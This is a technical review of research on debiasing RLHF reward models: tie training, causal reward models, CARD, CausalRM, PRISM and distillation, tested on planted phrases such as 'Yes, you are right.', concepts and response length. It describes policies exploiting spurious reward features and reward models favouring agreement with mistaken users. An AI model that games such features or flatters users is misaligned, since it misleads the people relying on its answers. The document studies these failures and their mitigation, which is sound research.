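If researchers know the feature and can change it exactly, they can avoid this problem. Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature and labels each response the winner with equal probability.

The formula given earlier for DPO with one core and one spurious feature shows the effect. A tie has no difference in quality and, because of the random label, no average difference in the spurious feature. It therefore leaves the numerator unchanged and adds only to $\Sigma_{ss}$, the spurious feature's average squared difference, in the denominator. If the ties add an amount $v$,

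$$\beta\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}(\Sigma_{ss}+v)-\Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

and the spurious weight shrinks as $v$ grows, whichever mechanism caused it.

For a reward model whose only input is the feature, no approximation is necessary. Let $k$ be the number of ties for every discordant pair in the original data. The best weight then satisfies

$$\sigma(w)=\frac{p+k/2}{1+k}$$

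where $p$ is the feature's reliability.

| Ties per discordant pair | Best weight, 80% reliability | Best weight, 100% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

A modest number of ties stops a perfectly reliable feature's weight from growing forever, but no finite number brings it to zero. The number needed grows with the number of discordant pairs. For the 100 list pairs that Zhang and colleagues planted, 900 ties would reduce the best weight to 0.20. A phrase in 10% of 700,000 chosen responses would need 630,000 ties to reach the same weight. Anyone who knows about a fixed phrase can delete it from the training data, so ties are more useful for features that belong in some responses and can't be deleted everywhere.

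### Choosing which ties to add

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues examine whether a small number of well-chosen ties can provide most of the benefit of training on ties. They first train a model on the ordinary preference pairs. Then, for each candidate tie, they measure the margin $m$, the difference between the implicit rewards the model gives the two responses.

Because the responses in a tie are equally good, any margin $m$ between their scores is an error. The gradient from a tie is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, so it is zero when the model already scores the responses equally. It grows with the size of the margin, then levels off.

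The margin alone doesn't determine how a tie affects reliance on the feature, because the adjustment may not point in the direction that most reduces overall reliance. Training on a tie also makes the model refit its other weights to the original pairs, and some ties can even increase reliance. Moya and colleagues derive an influence score that accounts for these effects. In a log-linear model, the score's predictions differed from the actual changes by 4.2% and were correct 99.8% of the time about whether a tie would raise or lower reliance.

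For a language model, influence takes a lot of computation and can only be approximated. Picking the ties with the largest absolute margins takes less. If the feature differences between tied responses follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the training data, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is its margin. The ties with the largest absolute margins are then the best choice when only the margins are known.

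Moya and colleagues tested both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using DPO on 5,000 preference pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was the choice between invented hotels described earlier. The seven irrelevant details followed the hotel's quality in 85% of cases and were random in the rest. Each tie paired the better hotel with a copy of itself that had another hotel's irrelevant details.

In the other task, the safe response to a prompt was always the preferred one. The researchers inserted up to eight small blue diamond emojis into each response, and the safe response had more of them in about 97.5% of pairs. Each tie paired the safe response, including its diamonds, with a copy that had none.

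The table shows accuracy on new pairs, averaged over three runs. "Reversed" means the correlation was the opposite of the one in training, and "random" means the feature gave no information about quality. "Chart only" marks results that the paper doesn't state as numbers.

| Ties added | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, random | Diamonds, reversed | Diamonds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 73.4% | chart only | 71.1% |
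| 100 with largest margins | 55.9% | chart only | 50.3% | chart only |
| 500 picked at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 with largest margins | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

The random pairs show whether the model overcorrected. A model that had learned to penalise diamonds would do well on reversed pairs but not on random ones, where the diamonds gave no information. Accuracy improved on both, so the ties reduced reliance on the feature and didn't just change its direction. Picking ties by influence worked about as well as picking them by margin for hotels and slightly worse for diamonds.

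With all 2,000 ties, the model still relied somewhat on the diamonds. It was right on 92.6% of pairs that followed the training correlation but only 75.5% of reversed ones. The average squared difference in reward between a response with diamonds and the same response without them fell from 20.69 to 0.70, so the typical difference fell from about 4.5 points to 0.8. The ties also lowered accuracy on pairs that followed the training correlation, from 96.1% to 92.6%, though there was no such loss for hotels.

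The full pool always gave the best correction, so selection saves training time but doesn't improve the final result. It may not save time if no trained model exists yet, because scoring the ties requires a model trained on the original pairs. The method makes more sense when a developer has already found a bias in a finished model and wants to retrain it.

When there were many ties, retraining from the beginning worked better than continuing to train the biased model. With all 2,000 ties in the hotel task, accuracy on reversed pairs was 95.3% after fresh training and 80.2% after continued training. Continued training also reduced the bias by one measure but increased it by another. Accuracy on the random pairs rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but the average squared difference between tied responses also rose, from 27.38 to 32.75. Further training may have made all reward differences larger, so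 that the irrelevant details mattered less relative to quality even though their absolute effect increased.

A single run with the larger Qwen3-4B (2025) gave a weaker correction for hotels. Accuracy on reversed pairs was 12.7% without ties and about 82% with all 2,000. With 500 ties, it was 62.6% when the ties with the largest margins were used and 27.2% when they were chosen at random. On diamonds, the full pool raised accuracy to about 80%, slightly better than the Llama model. One run can't show whether model size caused these differences.

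These accuracies all come from the implicit rewards the DPO-trained policy assigns to ready-made responses. Moya and colleagues didn't count how many diamonds the policy puts in its own answers, so this too is a test of reliance, not exploitation.

Outside such controlled tasks, finding two equally good responses is hard. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* noted that developers can't observe whether two answers are equally good, only whether they look equally good after careful inspection. Someone agreed and added that tie training can't improve a model beyond what that inspection can detect. It can still reduce the weight on features that mislead a quick reader but not a careful one, and on any other irrelevant features that differ between the tied answers.

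## Can a reward model be trained to ignore agreement with the user?

Researchers have trained reward models to rely less on a fixed phrase of agreement, but there is little evidence that this stops them from rewarding agreement with a user who is wrong. In the main test, where the user was right on every prompt, a change to the reward model's training loss cut the share of prompts on which the policy always wrote "Yes, you are right." from 93% to 20%.

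Borrowing responses from other prompts, as Liu and colleagues did, can't train a reward model to ignore agreement with the user, because that agreement disappears when a response is moved to another prompt, as does repetition of the user's keywords. The methods below keep the preference pairs unchanged and either change the loss or limit which information about a response can affect the reward.

### What it means to ignore a feature

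Let $T$ be a prompt and response together, and let $Z$ be a feature such as the phrase. Write $T(z)$ for what the text would have been if the feature had taken the value $z$. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$r(T(z))=r(T(z'))\quad\text{for all } z \text{ and } z'$$

Two responses can't differ only in a feature such as length, so Wang and colleagues look for a consequence of invariance that they can check without such pairs.

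The argument starts from a causal diagram in which the feature affects some parts of the text but not others. A counterfactually invariant reward can depend only on the parts the feature doesn't affect. In the diagram, those parts are also statistically independent of the feature, so the reward must be independent of it too. Responses with the feature and responses without it must therefore have the same distribution of rewards.

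Independence is necessary for invariance under this diagram, but it isn't sufficient, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose half of all responses are formal and half informal, whether or not they have the phrase, and a reward model scores them like this:

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| With the phrase | +1 | −1 |
| Without the phrase | −1 | +1 |

In both rows, half the responses get +1 and half get −1, so the reward is statistically independent of the phrase. But adding the phrase changes the reward of every response by 2 points.

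Independence is also necessary only if the diagram is right, and the diagram is usually wrong for a planted experiment. Suppose every chosen response is correct, every rejected one is wrong, and the phrase is in the chosen response 80% of the time and in the rejected one the other 20%. An ideal reward model ignores the phrase and gives correct responses $g$ points and wrong ones 0. Its average reward is $0.8g$ for responses with the phrase and $0.2g$ for those without, so it fails the independence test. Training it to pass would push it to give correctness less weight or to penalize the phrase.

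Comparing chosen responses only with other chosen responses, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones, avoids this problem. Every chosen response is correct whether or not it contains the phrase, so an ideal reward model passes the test. But in data without planted features, a reward model that judges quality perfectly will fail both tests for length if longer chosen responses really are better than shorter ones.

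### A penalty on differences between groups

The causal reward model, or CRM, adds a penalty to the usual loss when rewards are distributed differently in different groups. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. With rewards $a,a'$ drawn from one group and $b,b'$ from the other, its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

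The kernel $k$ measures how similar two rewards are. A common choice is $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, which is 1 for equal rewards and close to 0 for very different ones. With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it is positive even when two groups have the same average reward but different spreads.

If every response with the phrase scored 1 point and every other response scored 0, the squared discrepancy would be 0.79. With a gap of 3 points, it would be 1.98, close to its maximum of 2. The slope falls from 1.2 at the first gap to 0.07 at the second, so the penalty does little to reduce a bias that is already large compared with the kernel's width.

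A phrase gives two groups. For a feature with many possible values, Wang and colleagues sort responses into $M$ bins, such as ranges of length, and add up the discrepancies between all pairs of bins:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'})$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. With 30 bins, the largest number they tried for length, there are 435 pairs of bins.

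The unconditional CRM pools all responses before sorting them into bins, while the conditional CRM computes separate penalties for chosen and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues justify the conditional version by saying that the model's ability to produce the chosen responses is usually what matters. The calculation above gives a stronger reason to prefer it for planted phrases.

Either way, the penalty has to be estimated from a small batch. Of 32 chosen responses in the planted data, about 26 contain the phrase and six don't, so the conditional version has to estimate one side of its comparison from six rewards.

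### The test with "Yes, you are right."

Wang and colleagues planted the phrase in a set of 1,727 examples. In each prompt, the user asks a question, suggests the correct answer and adds that they aren't sure. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a 2024 model, on the chosen responses and ordinary conversations. They used the resulting model as the starting point for a reward model of each kind, and then for a policy trained on each reward model. They trained the policies using PPO for two passes with an initial KL weight of 0.01. They sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and report the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase, averaged over three PPO runs.

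| Reward model | Prompts on which all 50 responses have the phrase |
|---|---|
| Plain | 92.67% |
| Unconditional CRM | 62.64% |
| Conditional CRM | 19.78% |

This is one of the few tests of a correction that include training a policy on the planted reward model and counting the phrase in its output. The order of the results also fits the argument for the conditional version. But the measure makes it hard to tell how much the policies changed.

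A prompt counts only if all 50 of its responses contain the phrase. If each response has the same probability of containing it, independently of the others, that probability must be 99.8% for 92.67% of prompts to count, 99.1% for 62.64%, and 96.8% for 19.78%. So the fall from 93% to 20% could mean that the share of responses with the phrase fell by only 3 points.

At the other extreme, a policy might always use the phrase on some prompts and never on others, in which case the share of responses would have fallen from 93% to 20% as well. For the conditional CRM, the reported figure is consistent with the phrase appearing in anything from 20% to 98% of responses. (The description of the method also mentions checking whether the phrase appears in *any* of the 50, which would be a very different measure.)

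Wang and colleagues also don't report how often the phrase appeared before PPO, though fine-tuning had already made it the model's default. If the fine-tuned model matched the 80% rate in its training data, and its samples were independent, all 50 responses would have had the phrase on about one prompt in 70,000, and 19.78% would be a large rise. If overfitting or a low sampling temperature had made the model more uniform than its data, 19.78% could be a large fall.

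A reward model that ignores the phrase does not reward the policy for dropping it. If training with the conditional CRM drove the phrase below its starting rate, the reward model may have penalised it, or the policy may have dropped it while learning something else. Scoring the same responses with and without the phrase would help distinguish these explanations, but the published test includes only the policies' output.

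Even a perfect result on this test would be weak evidence about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because "Yes, you are right." was true in every prompt. Measuring false agreement would require training and testing on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On such prompts, the reward should not be fully invariant to agreement, since telling a mistaken user that they are right makes a response worse. The reward should depend on whether the agreement is justified, but not on whether it will please the user.

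### Planted concepts, and what the correction costs

Wang and colleagues also planted correlations in reviews of restaurants (Yelp), films (IMDB) and shoes (Amazon). They filtered each dataset so that every positive review was linked to a particular concept, such as food on Yelp. The task was to classify each review's sentiment, and the chosen response was the correct label. After PPO, they measured the policy's accuracy and a bias score, which is positive if the policy tends to label reviews that mention a concept as positive and negative if it tends to label them as negative.

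The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the average absolute value of the score.

| Dataset | Plain: accuracy, bias | Unconditional: accuracy, bias | Conditional: accuracy, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1%, 13.9 | 97.7%, 3.8 | 98.6%, 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9%, 18.2 | 88.0%, 11.7 | 57.6%, 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0%, 9.9 | 65.3%, 2.3 | 82.4%, 1.8 |

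The conditional CRM had the lowest average bias on all three datasets, but its accuracy on IMDB fell by 16 points to 57.6%, not far above guessing. A policy that guessed at random would have no bias, so part of the lower bias on IMDB may reflect lower accuracy. The penalty weight was 0.3 on IMDB and 0.1 on the other two datasets, which could explain the drop in accuracy. On IMDB, the unconditional version removed less of the bias but raised accuracy by 14 points.

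The Yelp results are hard to interpret. An 8-billion-parameter model can easily tell whether a restaurant review is positive, so the plain run's 70% accuracy suggests that something besides the planted concept went wrong. Food also had the smallest bias in magnitude under the plain reward model, at 7.3, compared with 18.9 for price and −15.5 for service. If food was the only concept planted on Yelp, most of the measured bias involved concepts that weren't planted.

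Two further experiments tested natural biases. For length, Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies with different settings of CRM and 56 with a plain reward model, most of them with an explicit length penalty. At a given length, the CRM policies tended to beat the starting model more often than the others did. Stronger penalties also made the reward model rank shorter responses higher, which could reflect either a weaker length bias or an overcorrection.

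The test for demographic bias sorted responses into 60 bins by the age, gender and race terms they contained. The overall discrimination score fell from 0.121 with the plain reward model to 0.084 with the conditional version and 0.058 with the unconditional one. Which version works better therefore depends on the feature, so a developer can't know which to use without testing for that feature.

### Separating the feature before training the reward model

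A reward model trained with a penalty on the reward still takes the whole response as input. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to remove the spurious feature $S$ from the input instead. Their method, CARD, first learns to represent each text as two lists of numbers. $\hat Z_S$ is meant to hold whatever is related to $S$, and $\hat Z_C$ everything else. The reward model then receives only $\hat Z_C$.

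The tool for this is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the text into a few numbers and a decoder tries to rebuild the text from them. Its loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log p(T\mid\hat Z)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\hat Z\mid T)\,\|\,p(\hat Z\mid S)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(\hat Z_C,S)$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second keeps the encoder's output close to a learned distribution, in which only the $\hat Z_S$ part may vary directly with the feature. (This $\beta$ is a weight inside the autoencoder, unrelated to the penalty on the policy.) The third is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence that is zero when $\hat Z_C$ carries no information about the feature.

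Many encoders could fit the same texts, so we need a guarantee that the learned split is the right one. Ng and colleagues prove two theorems about when $\hat Z_C$ contains exactly the same information as the true non-spurious variables $Z_C$.

Their first theorem applies when the training data record the feature $S$. It assumes that

- the text is an invertible function of the hidden variables, so that nothing about them is lost in the writing;
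- the autoencoder matches the true distribution of texts and features;
- $Z_C$ is independent of $S$;
- any event that depends on the spurious variables changes in probability between at least two values of $S$.

The proof is by contradiction. Since $\hat Z_C$ is independent of $S$, any event defined by $\hat Z_C$ has the same probability for every value of $S$. If $\hat Z_C$ depended on a spurious variable, some event defined by it would involve that variable, and by the last assumption that event's probability would change with $S$. This contradicts independence, so $\hat Z_C$ can't depend on the spurious variables.

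Planted data violate the third assumption for the same reason they violate the independence condition behind the unconditional CRM. If the phrase appears mostly in correct answers, correctness isn't independent of the phrase. Correctness then counts as spurious under the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that $\hat Z_C$ will keep it.

The other theorem uses differences between raters and doesn't require anyone to name the feature. Suppose one rater responds to variables 1 to 4 and another to variables 3 to 5. Only variables 3 and 4 matter to both, and the theorem gives conditions for recovering these shared variables. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of the variables that rater cares about, and the weights must differ enough between raters. To conclude that the shared variables are the non-spurious ones, Ng and colleagues also assume that every rater cares about every aspect of real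 quality and that no spurious feature sways all raters.

The last assumption is doubtful for agreement, because most people may like being told they are right. If they all do, the method will treat agreement as part of quality. It would also treat a planted phrase as a shared preference if the phrase was planted without regard to who rated the pair. Ng and colleagues tested only the version that is given the feature.

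### Testing CARD with the correlation reversed

Ng and colleagues planted the same phrase as Wang and colleagues, "Yes, you are right.", but by a different rule. The user suggests the correct answer in some prompts and a wrong one in others. When the user was right, the researchers put the phrase in front of the preferred response with a probability of 80%. When the user was wrong, they put it in front of the rejected response with a probability of 20%. In the test data, they lowered the first probability in steps from 80% to 10% and raised the second from 20% to 90%.

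So in the most reversed test set, most prompts with a mistaken user have a wrong answer that opens by telling the user they are right. This makes the experiment the closest one here to a test of false agreement. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on its worst test set, averaged over eight runs. The concept test used shoe reviews. In the training data, positive reviews mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size. The test data weakened this link and finally reversed it.

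| Reward model | Phrase, worst accuracy | Concept, worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47% | 31% |
| CRM | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was the only trained method to beat random scores on the concept test. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, a reward model that relied only on the phrase would be right on 30% of the most reversed pairs. It would have to guess on the half without the phrase, and the phrase would point to the wrong answer in nine tenths of the rest. The plain model was right on 47%, which is between that figure and an accurate judge's score.

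The task was hard for these models, which helps explain CARD's low score of 63%. Ng and colleagues also trained a reward model on data without the phrase, and CARD scored within 5 points of it on every test set. That model would therefore have scored at most about 68% where CARD scored 63%.

The language models were small and old, with BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder, and the reward model was a two-layer network on top. CRM also used BERT's representation of the text in this comparison, so its modest gain doesn't contradict the larger effects that Wang and colleagues found with Llama-3 8B. Ng and colleagues did tune CRM, using the best of five penalty weights. They trained no policy, so their results measure how much the reward model relies on spurious features, not whether a policy would exploit them.

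A further experiment on the shoe reviews shows which part of CARD did the work. Ng and colleagues trained reward models on each of the two lists of numbers and on both together:

| Input to the reward model | Worst accuracy | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Non-spurious list only | 60% | 0.15 |
| Spurious list only | 53% | 0.40 |
| Both lists | 55% | 0.42 |

Using both lists removes nothing, but it still raises the worst accuracy to 55%, from 31% for the plain reward model. So 24 of the 29 points that CARD gained came from using the autoencoder's representation, and only 5 from leaving out the spurious half. Leaving out that half mattered much more for the bias score, which it cut by almost two thirds. The spurious list alone still gave better-than-chance accuracy when the correlation was reversed, which suggests that it contained some information about sentiment.

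### Separating the feature without naming it

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also splits the response's representation in two, but without anyone specifying which feature is spurious. Its method has the confusingly similar name CausalRM. A language model turns the prompt and response into a vector $h$, and an encoder maps $h$ to a "causal" part $z^c$ with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$ with 512. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $z^c$.

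Three additions to the usual loss are supposed to produce the right split. A decoder must rebuild $h$ from both parts, so information left out of one has to go into the other. A penalty limits how much information each part can hold. A second reward model, the adversary, is trained to predict the preferred response from $z^{nc}$ alone, while the encoder is trained to make it fail through gradient reversal. This flips the sign of the adversary's error signal before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder's updates make the adversary's predictions worse instead of better.

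In theory, there is no clear reason for the method to work on a planted phrase. The adversary removes anything that predicts the label from the non-causal part, $z^{nc}$. A planted phrase predicts the label, so the adversary should push it out of $z^{nc}$, while the ordinary preference loss pulls it into the causal part, $z^c$. Nothing in the labels marks the phrase as spurious. The only direct pressure to keep it out of $z^c$ is the limit on information, and a phrase that is either present or absent takes very little information to encode.

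Yang and colleagues tested it on one anyway. They used Qwen2.5-7B (2024) and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and planted "Sure, here is the response:". They put it in front of chosen responses with a probability of 80% and rejected ones with a probability of 20%. This resembles the other two designs, but it is a stronger correlation if the two insertions were independent:

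| Experiment | Prevalence | Reliability | Best weight for the phrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |
| CARD, with equal numbers of both prompts | 50% | 80% | 1.39 |
| CausalRM, with independent insertions | 68% | 94% | 2.77 |

In the test data, chosen and rejected responses each had a 30% chance of starting with the phrase, so it no longer predicted which response was chosen. The table compares each method's accuracy with its accuracy when trained and tested on unaltered data. InfoRM limits the information in a single representation without splitting it, and GoalRM trains the representation to predict how good the finished response will be.

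| Reward model | Accuracy on similar data | Change | Accuracy on other datasets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 59.2% | −11.4 | 53.9% | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | −8.9 | 56.9% | −3.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 | 57.3% | −2.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 | 61.2% | −1.1 |

CausalRM lost the least accuracy, and it clearly didn't just follow the phrase. But a small drop in accuracy doesn't rule out a substantial bonus for the phrase. Because the phrase was inserted independently into each response, only 42% of test pairs have it in exactly one response, and in half of those it is in the better one, where a bonus doesn't lower accuracy. In the earlier example, where quality differences averaged 1 point with a standard deviation of 1.5, a full-point bonus for the phrase would lower accuracy on such a test by only 1.8 percentage points.

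Reliance on the phrase can't fully explain the plain model's large drop in accuracy, either. If it always preferred the response with the phrase, it would be right on half of the 42% and on 70.6% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 62%, but its actual accuracy was 59.2%. The altered training must also have made it worse at judging quality. It may have learned less about quality because the phrase already explained most of the labels, or because all the reward models in this test started from a language model that Yang and colleagues had first trained to use the phrase.

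Removing parts of the method didn't settle why it works. Without the adversary, accuracy on similar data fell from 70.6% to 67.3%. Without the limit on information in $z^c$, the one part that should directly discourage the phrase, that accuracy fell only to 70.1%, though accuracy on other datasets fell by 4 points. Without either limit, accuracy fell to 46%, which is below chance. A preference for the phrase couldn't cause this, because the phrase is equally common on both sides in the test. These versions may be worse reward models in general.

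CausalRM also did well without any planted feature. On mathematics problems similar to the training data, policies trained with it reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for the plain reward model. Its rewards varied less with response length than those of a reward model trained with an MMD penalty targeting length. However, Yang and colleagues didn't train a policy in the test with the planted phrase, and that phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", doesn't express agreement with anything the user has said.

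### Scoring agreement with another model

Agreement rarely comes as a fixed phrase. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) use GPT-4o to rate from 0 to 10 how much each response agrees with or flatters the user. Their method, PRISM, then trains the reward model so that its rewards track this rating less closely. PRISM handles several features at once, including length, variety of vocabulary and tone.

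PRISM changes the loss in two ways:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-\lambda_1K\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j\mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

$K$ measures how similar the two responses' feature scores are, and is 1 if the scores are all equal. Subtracting $K$ means that responses with similar features need a larger difference in reward, which gives those pairs more influence on training. The last term penalises correlation between the reward and each feature score $\Phi_j$ within a batch.

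The correlation penalty probably accounts for most of the effect. Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ above 0.1. When the two rewards are equal, a value of 0.1 gives a perfectly matched pair only 5% more influence than a pair with completely different features.

Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence, which is weaker than counterfactual invariance. A reward model could give high scores to both very blunt and very flattering responses and still show no correlation. The penalty can also remove too much. GPT-4o rates agreement in general, so a response that agrees with a user who is right would get a high rating. If users are right more often than not, agreement correlates with accuracy, and a reward model can reach zero correlation only by giving less credit for accurate answers. The feature scores also include helpfulness, which a reward model presumably should reward.

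On RM-Bench, a test set with subtle differences in content and style, PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while the rewards of a plain reward model based on the same Llama-3.1 8B were correlated with them. This shows that the penalty worked as designed on new data. It doesn't measure how much the rewards depend on agreement, because nobody changed the agreement in a response and scored it again. The biases in these experiments came from existing preference datasets, so the correct reward for agreement was unknown. PRISM's accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8%, slightly above the 87.0% of the best competing method based on Llama-3 8B.

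### Which methods have to be told the feature

| Method | Must be told the feature? | Planted feature | Policy trained on the planted reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | Yes, as bins | Phrase and concepts | Yes |
| CARD | Yes, in the version tested | Phrase and concepts | No |
| CausalRM | No | Phrase | No |
| PRISM | Yes, as scores | None in the main experiments | No |

A method that must be told which feature to correct for can correct only biases that someone has already noticed. Ye and colleagues list this as a limitation of PRISM. CausalRM avoids this limitation, but its designers can't direct it at a particular bias, and its success with the planted phrase still needs an explanation.

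Agreement is difficult even to specify as a spurious feature. A program can find "Yes, you are right." in a response, and a language model can rate how agreeable the response is, but neither method shows whether the user was right. Marking only agreement with wrong claims as spurious requires knowing the correct answers, and a developer who knows them could correct the preference labels directly.

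## What changes when the planted feature is length?

The correct reward for a planted phrase is zero, but nobody knows the correct reward for length, because a longer answer may contain useful detail or only padding. This makes a length bias harder to plant and a correction harder to judge, since removing all credit for longer answers can also be a mistake.

### Planting by choosing pairs

Researchers can't edit only the length of an answer, because adding words also adds content. Every answer also already has a length, and the two answers in a pair can differ by one word or by hundreds. So researchers can instead plant a length bias by changing the labels or choosing which pairs to keep.

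Suppose the longer answer wins 61% of pairs and the researchers want it to win 80%. They could flip the label in about half of the pairs that the shorter answer won, but 19% of all labels would then be wrong. They could instead discard about three fifths of those pairs. The remaining labels would be as accurate as before, but the content of the data would change. For example, if short answers often win because the longer one contains a mistake, the data would include fewer pairs that penalise mistakes.

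Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, planted a length bias by choosing pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They first trained a reward model on the human preferences and relabelled every pair to match its scores. After relabelling, the longer summary (at least 10% more tokens) won 61% of the time. From these pairs they drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, in which the longer summary's win rate ranged from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points.

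Choosing pairs by their winner has a simple effect. Among pairs that look alike to the reward model, it multiplies the odds that the longer summary won by the same factor. The best-fitting model therefore adds a constant to the log-odds of the longer summary winning. If the longer summary won a share $\rho$ of the chosen pairs, the constant is

$$\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}-\ln\frac{0.61}{0.39}$$

| Pairs won by the longer summary | Planted bonus for being longer |
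|---|---|
| 20% | −1.83 |
| 40% | −0.85 |
| 50% | −0.45 |
| 60% | −0.04 |
| 80% | +0.94 |

The 20% set is about twice as far from the original data as the 80% set, and even the 50% set contains a planted preference for short summaries. But a reward model that reproduced the oracle exactly would predict every label without a length bonus. As with a natural correlation, a reward model that measured quality more accurately would rely less on length.

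### What DPO and the distilled methods did

Fisch and colleagues trained policies from PaLM-2-XS (2023) on each of the seven sets. They compared several methods of their own with DPO and IPO, a DPO variant that aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

Their main method, distillation, first trains an ordinary reward model $r$ on the pairs. It then trains the policy so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the reward model's scores:

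$$\Big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

DPO can always lower its loss on a pair by making the gap between the two responses larger. Distillation instead has a finite target.

The ensemble version uses five reward models. Fisch and colleagues trained them on subsets in which the longer summary was preferred 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, so that their length bias would differ. In each batch, the policy learns from whichever reward model is closest to the policy's own implicit rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

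They measured success by the oracle's average reward for new summaries. The values appear only in a chart, but the paper states the main comparisons, all with $p<0.01$ against DPO and IPO:

| Pairs won by the longer summary | Result |
|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | All the distilled methods beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble was generally best |
| 70% and 80% | Distilling a single reward model worked best |

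The single reward model learned from the same biased pairs as DPO, so distilling from it doesn't directly correct for length. Distillation still did better than DPO at both ends of the range. Its finite target may therefore have helped in general, without making the policy less sensitive to length.

The ensemble addresses length. When the training data favored short summaries, the closest reward model was often one trained to favor long ones. Building such an ensemble requires knowing the feature in advance and having enough pairs that go against the bias. In the 20% set, the longer summary wins in only 6,000 pairs, so a subset in which it wins 80% of the time can contain at most 7,500 pairs. An ensemble made from different stages of one reward model's training did not improve results.

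The oracle itself gives longer summaries higher scores, because it learned from human ratings that favored them. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a policy handles length correctly. Fisch and colleagues also compared policies by reward, not summary length, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the policies exploited length.

Few published experiments deliberately set the length correlation in the training data. Most evidence comes from measuring existing reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026), for example, reports four rank correlations between reward and length, from 0.27 to 0.47, for reward models whose training was supposed to prevent length bias. Like the naive estimates described earlier, these correlations mix the effects of length and content.

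### How far a policy can exploit length

Unlike a planted phrase, length can keep growing. If the reward rises by $w$ points per word, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by an extra $e^{wL/\beta}$, where $L$ is its length in words. If lengths in the starting model follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ and are unrelated to the rest of the reward, the average length rises by

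$$\frac{w\,s^2}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy's response lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 words, and the KL penalty coefficient is $\beta=0.1$. A reward bonus of 0.2 points per 100 words would, by itself, raise the optimal policy's mean response length by 50 words. Halving $\beta$ doubles the increase.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train policies to write TL;DR summaries, with and without a KL penalty. The average summary length was 51 with a KL weight of 0.05 and 220 without the penalty. GPT-4 preferred the penalised policy's summaries 58% of the time.

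### A second model to absorb the bias

To make the reward model itself less biased, Shen and colleagues trained it together with a smaller model that was meant to learn the length bias. This is a product of experts, a method that combines models by multiplying their probabilities. For two reward models, that amounts to adding their scores. If $\Delta_{\text{main}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{bias}}$ are the score differences between the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

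$$-\log\sigma(\Delta_{\text{main}}+\Delta_{\text{bias}})$$

The main expert had 7 billion parameters and the bias expert 560 million. The bias expert also had a higher learning rate, and its input contained random noise to obscure the meaning of the text while leaving its length visible. After training, the researchers discarded the bias expert and used the main one for PPO.

Suppose the longer response wins 80% of pairs and the bias expert already gives it $\ln 4$ extra points. While the main expert is still neutral, each pair won by the longer response produces an update of size 0.2 toward length, and each pair won by the shorter one produces an update of size 0.8 away from it. The average push toward length is $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, so training does not teach the main expert the bias.

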